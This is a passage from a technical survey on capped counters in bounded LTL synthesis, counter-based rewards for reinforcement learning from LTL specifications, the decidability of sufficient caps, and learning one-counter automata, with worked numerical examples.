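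Each count has k + 3 possible values, from −1 to k + 1, so an automaton with n states gives (k + 3)ⁿ combinations. The example has 9 combinations for k = 0, of which play can reach two, and 16 for k = 1, of which play can reach three. An automaton with ten states and k = 10 has about 138 billion. *Towards Neural-Guided Program Synthesis for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Camacho and McIlraith, 2019) treats the game as lost when a count reaches k instead of k + 1, so its k is one higher for the same game.

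If the controller can win from some combination of counts, it can also win from any lower one, so a program only needs to store the highest winning combinations. For k = 1, the controller wins from six of the 16 combinations, and the single pair (0, 1) describes them all. *Acacia-Bonsai* (2022) presents a tool that works with such sets and reports that it is competitive with other modern tools. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (2022) notes that the tool also avoids building a deterministic automaton for the original formula. *Synthesis from LTL with Reward Optimization in Sampled Oblivious Environments* (2024) uses the same counts for controllers that must satisfy a formula and also earn a high reward.

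### Why some cap is large enough

A controller that wins with cap k satisfies the original formula, because a run with at most k bad visits has finitely many. But a controller can satisfy the formula and still lose the game. A robot that always takes ten steps to answer a call satisfies the formula but loses for every k below 10. A robot that answers the first call after one step, the second after two and the nth after n also satisfies it, but loses for every k.

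That last robot has to remember how many calls it has answered, so no finite controller can behave this way. For finite controllers, a large enough cap always exists:

1. Take a controller with m states that satisfies the formula, and an automaton with f bad states.
2. Suppose some run made more than m × f bad visits. There are only m × f pairs of controller state and bad automaton state, so two of these visits would have the same pair.
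3. The environment could then repeat the inputs it sent between those two visits. The controller would respond in the same way each time, and the run would return to the bad state forever.
4. This contradicts the assumption that the controller satisfies the formula. Every run therefore makes at most m × f bad visits, and the controller wins with k = m × f.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* gives this bound. Choosing k before finding a controller also requires a limit on m. Balachander and colleagues cite the result that if an automaton with n states describes a realizable task, some controller with 2^O(n log n) states satisfies it. The sufficient cap is therefore exponential in the size of the automaton in the worst case. With a constant of 1 in the exponent, ten automaton states would give a controller of up to 10¹⁰ states and a cap of 10¹¹.

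So no cap is exact for this task, but if a controller exists, some cap is high enough for synthesis to find one. The earlier sections were about whether the capped machine treats every history correctly, while synthesis only needs one controller whose histories all stay under the cap.

### Raising k step by step

A controller that wins with one cap also wins with every higher cap. A tool can therefore start at k = 0, solve the game, and raise k by one after each failure. Many tasks need a cap far below the worst case, and a lower cap gives a smaller game that is much quicker to solve. *Synthesis from LTL Specifications with Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2012) caps both the number of bad visits and an energy level like the battery charge in the previous section. Here too, raising either cap never turns a win into a loss, and a win with any pair of caps proves that the task is realizable.

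Some tools limit the size of the controller instead. *Synthesis of coordination programs from linear temporal logic* (2019) contrasts Acacia+, which caps bad visits, with BoSy, which searches for a controller with at most N states. By the argument above, a controller with N states never needs a cap above N × f, so limiting the number of states also limits the cap needed.

Finkbeiner and Schewe point out in *Bounded Synthesis* that raising the limit step by step leads the search towards the simplest solutions, which they say are often the most useful. But a simple solution can satisfy the formula in a way the designer did not want. In the example, a robot that stands at the gate forever wins with k = 1 and never patrols. Balachander and colleagues found the same problem with a formula for sharing a resource between two processes. Three tools returned a controller that ignored requests and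 gave each process access in turn. After they added two short examples of the desired behaviour, their own method found a controller that responded to requests.

### What a failure proves

In a safety game, one of the two players always has a winning strategy. So if the controller can't win with cap k, the environment can force more than k bad visits against any controller, but not necessarily infinitely many. In the example, the environment can beat every controller at k = 0 with one call, but the controller has a winning strategy at k = 1.

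By contrast, the task is impossible if the robot must be at the gate exactly one step before each call, because it would have to predict what people will do. The environment can make the robot's first prediction wrong, and the automaton then stays in a bad state forever. With cap k, the robot loses the game after k + 1 visits to that state, so raising k only delays the loss. A designer who sees failures at k = 0, 1 and 2 can't tell from these results alone whether the task is impossible or needs k = 3.

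Failure to find a controller with cap k proves the task impossible only if k is large enough. The algorithm of Balachander and colleagues therefore reports "unrealizable" only after failing at every value of k up to the worst-case bound. A designer who stops it earlier can conclude only that no controller exists within the caps tried.

The meaning of k also depends on how the program counts. *Safraless Synthesis for Epistemic Temporal Specifications* (Bozianu, Dima and Filiot, 2014) applies its cap B to each bad state separately. With three bad states and B = 5, a run may make up to 15 bad visits in total. A failure with this cap therefore shows that no controller keeps the total at 5 or below, but one might still keep it at 15 or below.

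Large games are hard to solve even when the right k is known. Camacho and McIlraith trained a neural network to estimate how high the counts would rise if the environment played as well as possible, and used these estimates to guide the search for a controller. They verified each controller, so errors in the network could delay the search but not produce a wrong answer. The estimates guided the search effectively for relatively small formulas.

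### Counting good visits while an agent learns

Synthesis has to plan for every possible input. An agent that learns by trial and error can instead aim for the highest probability of success in an environment with unknown random transitions. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) gives such an agent a capped counter of good visits. Shao's later thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, restates the method.

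They translate the formula into a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if the run visits a good automaton state infinitely often. Their automaton is deterministic except at certain points, where the agent chooses the next automaton state as an extra action. For "eventually stay on cells marked a forever", the agent uses this action to declare that it will stay on such cells from now on. If it later leaves them, the automaton moves to a state from which it never accepts.

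The product also includes a counter n, which starts at zero and rises by 1 with each move to a good automaton state. It saturates at K and never falls.

Shao and Kwiatkowska explain the counter with a small grid. The agent must eventually stay on cells marked a and never enter a cell marked c. From the start it can go two ways:

- Going up leads along nine cells marked a, and then to an unmarked cell that the agent can't leave. This route always fails.
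- Going down leads to a random gate. With probability 0.8, the agent can continue along an unmarked corridor to a cell marked a, where it can stay forever. Otherwise it lands on c and fails.

The best policy goes down and succeeds 80% of the time. If the machine counted K good visits as success, going up would be the best policy for every K up to 9. A cap of 10 would give the right policy here only because the dead end has nine marked cells.

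Shao and Kwiatkowska avoid this problem because their counter does not affect whether a run succeeds. A run succeeds if it visits good automaton states infinitely often, whether or not the counter is full in those states. They prove that the highest probability of success is the same in the product as in the original task for every K, including K = 0. K affects only the rewards, so a low cap can slow learning but does not change the condition for success. In bounded synthesis, a low cap makes the task stricter because k is part of the condition the controller must satisfy.

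### Rewards that add up to at most one

Each good visit pays a reward R_n, which depends on the counter and lies above zero and at or below a limit U. Every other step pays nothing. The discount also varies. After a reward of r, the method multiplies later rewards by 1 − r, and after a step without a reward it multiplies them by γ. If the agent makes good visits one after another, the total after m visits is

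R₀ + (1 − R₀)R₁ + … = 1 − (1 − R₀)(1 − R₁)…(1 − R_(m−1)).

The total approaches 1 if the good visits continue forever, and it never exceeds 1. If U is small and γ is close to 1, a run that succeeds has a total near 1, and a run that fails after a few good visits has a total near 0. The expected return is then close to the probability of success.

The counter lets the designer give small rewards for early good visits and larger ones for later visits. In their experiments, Shao and Kwiatkowska set R_n = U × n/K. With U = 0.1 and K = 10, the rewards rise from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01. The first reward is zero, which is just outside their definition. Nine good visits then add up to 0.31, compared with 0.61 if each earned 0.1, so the agent is much less drawn to the dead end.

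Their main theorem states that, for every formula and every finite environment, there are values of U and γ for which any policy that maximises the return also maximises the probability of success. The proof compares deterministic policies that depend only on the current product state. There are finitely many of these, so there is a gap between the best probability of success and the next best. If each policy's return is close enough to its probability of success, a policy with a lower probability of success can't have the highest return. A smaller gap requires a smaller U and a γ closer to 1.

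However, the rewards must not be too small for the chosen γ. If good visits come at every second step and γ = 0.99, an endless run has a value of 0.92 when each visit gives a reward of 0.1, but only 0.09 when each gives 0.001. The bound in the proof is calculated as if all rewards were as large as U, so it does not reflect this condition. Keeping the reward at a full counter equal to U, as in the experiments, avoids the problem.

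### Choosing U and γ

Shao and Kwiatkowska also give a rule for choosing U and γ. Let C be the expected number of good visits before the agent fails permanently, D the expected number of other steps before it reaches a region where success is certain, and N the expected number of steps between good visits in that region. Assuming a gap of about 0.5, they recommend U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C × N + D). For the grid, they estimate C and D at about 10 and N at 1, and conclude that U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95 guarantee an optimal policy.

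The grid is small enough to check this by calculating the return of each route. The table leaves out the step in which the agent makes its declaration.

| Reward for a good visit | γ | Going up (never succeeds) | Going down (succeeds 80% of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01n | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| always 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| always 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 0.01n | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
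| 0.05n | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

The third row contradicts the recommendation. A constant reward of 0.1 satisfies their definition, but with γ = 0.95 the agent earns more on the route that always fails. The unmarked corridor is ten steps long, and discounting over that length reduces the later reward by 40%. To avoid this with the same constant reward, γ would have to be above about 0.971. The theorem still holds for this grid, since it only guarantees that suitable values exist.

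The last two rows match experiments that Shao and Kwiatkowska ran to test how sensitive the method is. The agent did not converge to the optimal policy when they lowered γ to 0.9 or raised U to 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the two routes are worth almost the same, and at U = 0.5, the dead end is worth more. Setting U = 0.01 or γ = 0.995 instead did no harm. Changing K affected learning only mildly and did not affect whether the final policy was optimal.

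When C and D are unknown, the recommended substitute for both is |S|/p, where |S| is the number of states and p is the smallest transition probability. This isn't a safe upper bound either. Suppose an agent must succeed ten times in a row, each time with probability 1/2, and starts over after any failure. This environment has 11 states, so |S|/p is 22, but the agent needs 2,046 steps on average.

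### Leaving the counter out of the table

Shao and Kwiatkowska leave the counter out of the agent's table, so the table doesn't grow with K. The program still uses the counter to calculate rewards. As in the letter grid, the agent doesn't need the count because the best actions don't depend on it.

They also claim that Q-learning with this smaller table converges to an optimal policy. They argue that each entry converges to its value with the counter at zero, but the grid shows a difficulty with this step. An agent that goes up and makes its declaration on the first marked cell reaches the ninth with the counter at 8. With the rising rewards, its next good visit gives a reward of 0.08, while the value with the counter at zero would use a reward of 0. The entry therefore depends on the counter values that occur in training. The smaller table may still lead to the right policy, but the evidence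 for this comes from the experiments.

The method can also use counterfactual updates. These go through the automaton states but, unlike those of Bester and colleagues, keep the counter at its current value, so raising K doesn't increase the computation they need.

### Experiments with the counter

Shao and Kwiatkowska tested their method with the counter alone, with counterfactual updates alone, and with both. They ran each experiment 100 times with U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. At regular intervals they evaluated the current policy with PRISM rather than by its rewards. PRISM calculates the exact probability that a policy satisfies a formula.

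| Environment | Task | K | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a random gate | eventually stay on a, never enter c | 10 | 100 |
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 cells | keep returning to camp a or to camp b, never fall into a hole | 10 | 200 |
| Office with icy patches | patrol between a and b, or write a letter and then patrol between tea and workplace, never hit an obstacle | 5 | 1,000 |

On the ice, the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The office task uses a lower K because the patrol points are far apart and an episode contains fewer good visits, so the reward has to rise faster.

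They compared these versions with three earlier methods, two of which also have optimality guarantees. In the gate grid, the version with both additions did best. The two earlier methods with guarantees learned more slowly, and the third did not converge. On the frozen lake, both versions with counterfactual updates reached the optimal policy after about 150,000 steps, while the earlier methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million. In the office, the version with both additions again learned fastest, followed by counterfactual updates alone and then the counter alone.

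One of the earlier methods, published by Bozkurt and others in 2019, is equivalent to the new one with K = 0 and no counterfactual updates, and it ran with matching values of U and γ. Comparing it with the counter-only version therefore nearly isolates the counter's effect. The counter-only version learned faster in the gate grid. On the frozen lake, most of the improvement seems to come from counterfactual updates, since adding the counter to them made little difference.

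The counter had a clearer effect in the office. The agent needed 70.2 seconds of computing time to converge with counterfactual updates alone and 27.5 seconds with both. Each step took slightly longer with both, but the agent needed fewer steps, about 0.7 million instead of 2 million if the program ran at a constant speed.

These results show faster learning but don't test the guarantee in the larger environments. For the frozen lake, the general rule would give U of about 0.005 and γ of about 0.99992, far stricter than the values in the experiment. The agents found optimal policies anyway, and Shao and Kwiatkowska could confirm this only because they had a complete model of the lake to give PRISM.

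## Finding out whether any cap is large enough

In bounded synthesis, a tool can raise its cap step by step, because some cap is high enough whenever a finite controller exists. For a counter machine, whether a program can compute the smallest safe cap depends on how many counters the machine has and on what the cap has to preserve.

### Three questions about a cap

A designer could be asking any of these:

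- Can any finite machine express the task?
- Does this counter machine, capped at K, express the task?
- Can the agent still reach the reward under the cap?

The answers can differ, as the parity task from the section on thresholds shows. A ring of two states is enough to require C after an even number of A's and D after an odd number, but a designer might write a counter machine instead. In this machine, each A raises the counter. After B arrives, the machine makes a series of silent moves, each of which lowers the counter by 1 and switches between control states e and o, starting from e. When the counter reaches zero, the machine waits for C if it is in e and for D if it is in o.

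This counter machine is correct, but any cap on its counter changes the task. If the counter saturates at K, it loses the parity, as before. Under the rejecting rule, K + 1 A's lead to failure. The reward is still reachable even with K = 0, because B followed by C earns it.

The table compares three tasks from earlier sections, assuming that the environment can produce events in any order.

| Task | Finite machine exists | Smallest exact cap, saturating rule | Smallest cap that keeps the reward reachable |
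|---|---|---|---|
| C after fewer than M A's, D after M or more | yes | M | 0 |
| C after an even number of A's, D after an odd number | yes | none | 0 |
| One coffee per letter | no | none | 1 |

### Testing whether a finite machine exists

An algorithm can decide whether a machine with one stack, and so also one with one counter, has an equivalent finite machine. *A Regularity Test for Pushdown Machines* (Stearns, 1967) proved this for deterministic pushdown machines, which accept or reject a sequence of events using a stack. Stearns showed that if an equivalent finite machine exists, then one exists below a certain size, which depends only on the number of control states and stack symbols. The algorithm can therefore compare the pushdown machine with every finite machine up to that size.

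The proof uses an idea closely related to capping. *Decision Problems for Deterministic Pushdown Automata on Infinite Words* (Löding, 2014) explains that if the task is regular, every configuration above a certain height has the same future as some lower one. A finite machine can keep the low configurations and redirect each transition that would go higher to an equivalent low configuration. In the parity task with K = 1, an A at a count of 1 leads back to 0, which gives the ring of two states. A finite range of counter values is therefore enough for parity, and the saturating and rejecting rules fail because they send the overflow to a configuration with a different future.

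Stearns did not consider his algorithm practical. Computational Complexity's *Richard Stearns (1936-2026)* (2026), a blog obituary, gives his size limit as n^(n^(n^O(n))), where n is the number of states plus the number of stack symbols. Valiant (1973) removed one level of exponentials in his thesis, and his 1975 paper gives a limit of 2^(2^O(n)), which matches a known lower bound. If the hidden constants were 1, then for n = 3 Stearns's limit would have more than three trillion digits, while Valiant's 1975 limit would be 256.

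Even with a single counter, the finite machine can be far too large to use. *Equivalence of Deterministic One-Counter Automata is NL-complete* (Böhm, Göller and Jančar, 2013) gives an example based on prime numbers. Suppose the agent sees N A's and then one of ten doors, and door i is right if N is divisible by the i-th prime. The counter machine gives each door a ring with as many states as its prime and counts down around that ring in silent moves. The rings take 2 + 3 + 5 + … + 29 = 129 states. A finite machine has to track every remainder before the door appears, so it needs 2 × 3 × 5 × … × 29 = 6,469,693,230 states. The saving depends on the silent moves, since Böhm and colleagues note that one-counter machines without them also need exponentially many states for this family of tasks.

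Deciding whether an equivalent finite machine exists is much easier for one counter than for a general stack. Böhm and colleagues outline a test, without a full proof, that compares each configuration with a version of the machine that ignores whether the counter is empty and tracks only its remainders. No equivalent finite machine exists exactly when the original machine can reach some control state with infinitely many counter values, each of which has a continuation that gives the two versions different outcomes. In the parity task, the counter can grow forever, but only its remainder matters. In the coffee task, after N letters, the outcome of N coffees and an exit depends on whether the counter is empty, whatever N is.

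They state that this problem is NL-complete. NL is the class of problems that a nondeterministic program can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, and all of them can also be solved in polynomial time.

Machines with a general stack also have a polynomial-time test if each event always adds a symbol to the stack, always removes one or always leaves the stack unchanged. *Beyond Language Equivalence on Visibly Pushdown Automata* (2009) gives a test for such processes, and *Decision Problems for Subclasses of Rational Relations over Finite and Infinite Words* (2018) gives one for deterministic automata. The letter task nearly has this form, because letters raise the count and coffees lower it.

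### Comparing a counter with its capped version

A designer who has chosen K can ask whether the capped machine and the original give the same rewards. Since a finite machine is a counter machine that never uses its counter, this is a case of the equivalence problem for deterministic one-counter automata. Valiant and Paterson first solved it in 1975, with an algorithm whose running time is roughly exponential in the square root of the number of states. Böhm and colleagues proved that the problem is NL-complete. The main step in their proof is to show that any two such automata that differ will differ on some sequence of events whose length is polynomial in their sizes, though they do not calculate the polynomial.

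For a capped machine, a simpler argument gives an explicit number. We run the environment, the capped machine and the original machine side by side. The environment and the capped machine are finite, so the combined system still has only one counter. We add a "disagreement" state, which the system enters as soon as the two machines give different rewards. The cap is exact if and only if this state is unreachable.

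Chistikov, Czerwiński and colleagues (2015), in *Shortest paths in one-counter systems*, prove that if a one-counter automaton with N control states can reach an accepting state at all, it can do so in at most 14N² steps. Suppose the environment has 50 states. The letter machine has four control states, including success and failure, and its capped version with K = 2 has eight. Combining the environment with both machines gives an automaton with 50 × 4 × 8 + 1 = 1,601 control states, so if the two machines can disagree at all, they can do so within about 36 million steps.

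This larger limit covers the unbounded counter, while the earlier limit of 4,000 labels applied only to two capped machines. In practice, a search would find a disagreement much sooner if the office has enough letters, because three letters, two coffees and an exit are enough to produce one under the saturating rule.

The designer can also use the same combination to find the direction of the error, by having one state for when only the capped machine gives reward and another for when only the original does. A permissive cap makes the first state reachable, and a conservative cap makes only the second reachable.

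### A cap that keeps the goal within reach

Sometimes a designer only wants to know whether a task is possible, for example before using computing time for training. A much weaker requirement is then enough: if some history reaches the goal with the unbounded counter, some history must also reach it with the capped one.

Chistikov and colleagues published the relevant theorem in 2015 and a full version in 2019. It covers systems with N control states and one counter that changes by at most 1 per step and can be tested for zero. If such a system can get from one configuration with the counter at zero to another such configuration, it can do so in at most 14N² steps. Earlier proofs gave a cubic limit, and known examples needed quadratically many steps, so the new limit is optimal up to a constant factor.

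If a path of at most 14N² steps starts at a count of zero, reaches h and returns to zero, it includes at least h steps up and h steps down, so h is at most 7N². A cap of 7N² therefore leaves at least one path to the goal intact.

If the goal is instead a control state with any counter value, the designer can add a loop at the goal that lowers the counter. The theorem then gives a short path that reaches the goal and returns the counter to zero. The designer needs only the part of this path up to the first visit to the goal, where the counter never exceeds 7N² either.

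The hard part of the proof is handling shortest paths on which the counter gets large. If a path repeats a configuration, we can cut out the steps in between, so a shortest path visits each counter value at most N times. If the counter stayed below a fixed multiple of N, the path's length would therefore be at most quadratic in N, but the counter may have to reach values near N². For the parts of the path where the counter is large, Chistikov and colleagues find one loop that raises it by A and another that lowers it by B. They repeat both loops enough times to keep the counter well above zero in the middle of the path. They can then cut out sections of the middle whose effect on the counter is a multiple of the greatest common divisor of A and B, and compensate by changing the number of times they repeat each loop.

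One of their examples becomes a version of the letter task if the agent must stop collecting at a multiple of ten letters and stop delivering at a multiple of nine coffees, with equal numbers of both. The smallest solution is 90 letters and 90 coffees. The system needs ten control states for the letters, nine for the coffees and two for the start and end, so N = 21 and 7N² = 3,087. Under the rejecting rule, any cap below 90 makes the goal unreachable, so a cap proportional to N would not be enough in general.

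The cap can be lower than 7N². Chistikov and colleagues cite an earlier result by Etessami, Wojtczak and Yannakakis, who showed that getting from a count of 1 down to 0 never requires a count above N². If a path between two configurations at zero is cut wherever its counter is zero, each piece that leaves zero first steps up to 1 and then returns to 0, so the result applies to it. A cap of N² is therefore enough between configurations at zero, which gives 441 in the example. The 14N² theorem is still useful for bounding the number of steps.

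For a reward machine in an environment, N is the number of combinations of environment state and control state. With 100 cells and the letter machine's four control states, N is 400, N² is 160,000 and 7N² is 1.12 million.

### What this cap does not preserve

These caps guarantee that reachable goals stay reachable, but under the saturating rule they can make impossible goals reachable. Suppose a machine gives a reward only when the number of letters is even, the number of coffees is odd and the counter is at zero, which no history can satisfy. The machine needs five control states, not counting the failure state, so 7N² = 175. With the counter capped at 175, an agent can collect 176 letters, deliver 175 coffees and earn the reward. The rejecting rule avoids this because every history that does not fail has the same counter values as it would without the cap. A test of whether a task is possible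 should therefore use the rejecting rule.

Even under the rejecting rule, a cap can change the reward of an individual history. The letter machine on its own has N = 4, so the cap is 112. An agent that collects 113 letters and delivers 113 coffees completes the intended task but gets no reward. The theorem guarantees only that some other history, such as one letter and one coffee, still earns the reward.

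The guarantee also doesn't cover probabilities. In the letter grid, a cap of 1 keeps the reward reachable because the square may switch after the first visit. But if it switches with probability 0.05, the count exceeds 1 in 95% of episodes. A similar limit appears in *Nondeterministic Space and Time from Backward Feedback* (Farhat and Didehvar, 2026), which uses a short-path theorem to analyse a random clock that can climb arbitrarily high. The theorem makes it possible to check which states the process can return to, which is enough when the answer must be right with probability one. The paper notes that if a small chance of error is allowed, the existence of paths doesn't determine how large that chance is.

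The limit on step size matters. The countdown for the threshold task needs about six control states, so 7N² is about 252, but on the first A it adds M − 1, or 999,999 when M = 1,000,000, to the counter. A designer can still apply the theorem by splitting the large step into single ones, with a control state for each, but N then rises to about a million.

### Why two counters defeat every algorithm

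With two counters, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the counters stay bounded. Minsky showed in the 1960s that a program with two counters can simulate any computer program. By Turing's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it halts. An algorithm that could always recognise bounded counters would contradict this:

1. Take any program with counters a and b, both starting at zero. Add a third counter, t, that rises by 1 with every instruction.
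2. If the program halts, t stops rising, and all three counters have a largest value. If it runs forever, t grows without limit.
3. Store all three counts in one counter as the number 2^a × 3^b × 5^t, and use a second counter as working space. To raise a by 1, the machine doubles the number: it repeatedly takes 1 from the first counter and adds 2 to the second, then moves the result back. To lower a, it halves the number.
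4. To test whether a is zero, the machine moves the number across one unit at a time while switching between two control states. This shows whether the number is odd, which is the case exactly when a is zero.
5. The resulting machine has two counters, and they stay bounded if and only if the original program halts.

The machine can execute one instruction at every step of an episode, whatever the agent does, so the problem arises even in an environment with a single state. The third counter is necessary because a program can also run forever in a loop where a and b stay small.

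A small addition extends the result to all three questions about caps. The machine runs the original two-counter program and, if the program halts, empties its counters and starts the task with letters and coffees. If the program never halts, the machine never gives a reward, so a finite machine with one state is equivalent to it and a cap of 0 with the rejecting rule is exact. If the program halts, the reward is reachable, no finite machine expresses the task, and no cap is exact. An algorithm that answered any of the three questions for every two-counter machine would therefore decide whether programs halt.

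Many machines are still easy to analyse. In the office, a limit on the number of letters gives an exact cap, and a limit on episode length gives one for any number of counters. The designer has to supply such a reason for each machine, because no general test can find one whenever it exists.

### Asking whether some battery is large enough

The section on batteries covered energy games whose capacity is given in advance. In *Limit Your Consumption! Finding Bounds in Average-energy Games*, Larsen, Laursen and Zimmermann (2015) study games in which the capacity is unknown. One question is whether some capacity lets the player survive forever under the strong bound, where overcharging loses the game. They report that an algorithm can decide this in doubly exponential time, or in exponential time if the charges are written in unary, with one mark per unit.

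They use this result to answer another question: can the player keep the long-run average level below some threshold, without ever running out? A low average does not by itself limit the highest level, because the player might allow ever higher peaks at ever longer intervals. Larsen and colleagues prove that the player can always avoid this:

1. Suppose a strategy keeps the average at or below t. Whenever the level rises above t, it must later come back down, and for any given history up to that point the peak in between is finite.
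2. When the level first exceeds t, it lies between t + 1 and t + W, where W is the largest single charge. There are only finitely many combinations of such a level and a position in the graph.
3. For each combination, choose a history under the old strategy that leads there and has the lowest possible later peak.
4. A new strategy continues each time as if that history had occurred. Its peaks can then take only finitely many values, and the largest of these is a sufficient capacity.

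The proof establishes that a capacity exists but gives no limit on its size, because the peaks depend on the original strategy.

The question is much easier in a recharge game, where every ordinary edge uses up energy and special edges refill the battery completely. Larsen and colleagues show that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether some capacity is enough. Starting with a full battery, the player mainly needs a strategy that keeps returning to a charger. This strategy can depend only on the current position, so it never takes more steps between chargers than the graph has positions. With 50 positions and a largest drain of 4 units per edge, a capacity of 200 is enough if any capacity is.

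A B-automaton's definition sets no bound on its counters. The automaton can raise its counters and reset them to zero, but it cannot test them. The value of a history is the smallest k for which some accepting run keeps every counter at or below k. For example, for the robot that answers calls at the gate, a counter could rise at each step while a call is waiting and return to zero when the robot arrives. The value is then the longest waiting time. An algorithm can decide whether a single k is large enough for all the histories that a B-automaton accepts, even with several counters. The two-counter construction doesn't apply because it relied on zero tests to choose the next instruction.

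### Learning a counter from its first few values

If the designer doesn't have the counter machine, a learning algorithm can try to reconstruct it from answers about individual histories. The standard method for finite automata is Angluin's L*, in which a learner asks a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the unknown automaton accepts a given sequence. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample. The learner groups sequences that have led to the same answers with every continuation tried so far, and splits a group when a new continuation leads to different answers for two of its members.

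Bruyère, Pérez and Staquet (2021), in *Learning Realtime One-Counter Automata*, extend this method to automata with one counter and no silent moves. Their learner can also ask for the counter's value after a sequence, and it can ask whether a finite automaton is correct for all sequences on which the counter stays at or below k. The method first learns a finite automaton for small counts and then looks for the rule that continues it. For letters and coffees it works roughly as follows:

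1. The learner chooses a small k and learns a finite automaton that accepts the valid histories with at most k letters. This is the capped machine under the rejecting rule.
2. It arranges the states in levels by counter value. Level 3 contains the collecting state with three letters and the delivering state with three coffees owing.
3. It looks for a pattern in the transitions between levels. Here a letter always leads up one level and a coffee always leads down one.
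4. It replaces the repeated levels with a counter and proposes the result to the teacher. If the teacher returns a counterexample, the learner continues with a larger k.

The method relies on a theorem by Neider and Löding for automata in which each event fixes the counter's movement. Each level has a limited number of states, and from some level onwards the transitions repeat periodically. Bruyère and colleagues use the observed counter values to connect the more general automata to this case. They tested their learner on random automata and on a program that checks the structure of documents in JSON, a common data format with nested brackets.

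In the worst case, the learner needs exponential time and exponentially many queries, because the pattern may take many levels to repeat. *Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time* (Penelle and Sreejith, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which the agent sees n A's, then a symbol for one of several primes, and must then complete a matching sequence. The sequence is valid only if the prime divides n. With the primes 2 and 3, the repeating block has 12 states. With the first ten primes, the pattern repeats only after 6,469,693,230 levels, as in the example with doors.

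### A polynomial-time learner

Penelle and Sreejith avoid waiting for the pattern to repeat. Their algorithm, OL*, learns any deterministic one-counter automaton in time polynomial in the number of states of the smallest one for the task, without querying counter values. But the teacher must always give a shortest possible counterexample, unless it can instead check whether two automata agree on all sequences up to a given length.

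The algorithm relies on a result by Böhm and colleagues: if two one-counter automata differ, they do so on a fairly short sequence. A proposed automaton of limited size that is correct up to the corresponding length is therefore correct on all sequences. The learner first uses L* to learn a finite automaton that is correct up to a polynomial length L. This automaton need not be large, because the counter cannot exceed L in L steps, so an unknown automaton with n control states can reach at most n × (L + 1) configurations.

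To recover the counter, the learner then looks for sequences of states that correspond to one control state with counts of i, i + d, i + 2d and so on, where d is at most n². It cannot recognise these sequences directly, but it can construct a polynomial number of candidates, at least one of which is genuine. It uses the candidates to label the states of the finite automaton, and the labels become control states of the new counter machine.

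The resulting machine may be larger than the smallest possible one, but only by a polynomial amount. Finding the smallest is NP-hard even when each event determines how the counter changes. A designer who already has a one-counter machine can run the same algorithm to shrink it, with the same guarantee on size.

### What a learner without counters returns

A learner limited to finite machines, such as L*, can solve the parity task by finding the two-state ring. On the task with letters and coffees, it never finishes if the teacher checks histories of every length, because each automaton it proposes fails on some longer history and it has to add more states. This growth alone doesn't prove that no finite machine exists, since a task with a threshold of one million would also make the learner propose larger and larger machines for a long time.

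If the learner only has to be correct up to length L, it finishes, and its result is exact for episodes of at most L steps. For L = 5, the letter machine with K = 2 and the rejecting rule is enough. The learned machine's behavior on longer histories depends on how the learner fills in transitions that the evidence doesn't determine.

Suppose all the training histories contain at most two letters. They don't determine where a third letter should lead from (u, 2). The learner could send it back to (u, 2), which gives a saturating cap, or to failure, which gives a rejecting cap. It could also send it to (u, 1), and the machine would then reward three letters followed by a single coffee and an exit. All three machines have the same number of states and fit the data equally well, so a preference for small machines doesn't decide between them. The designer can settle this by adding histories with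 three letters to the training data, but the same choice then arises for a fourth letter.
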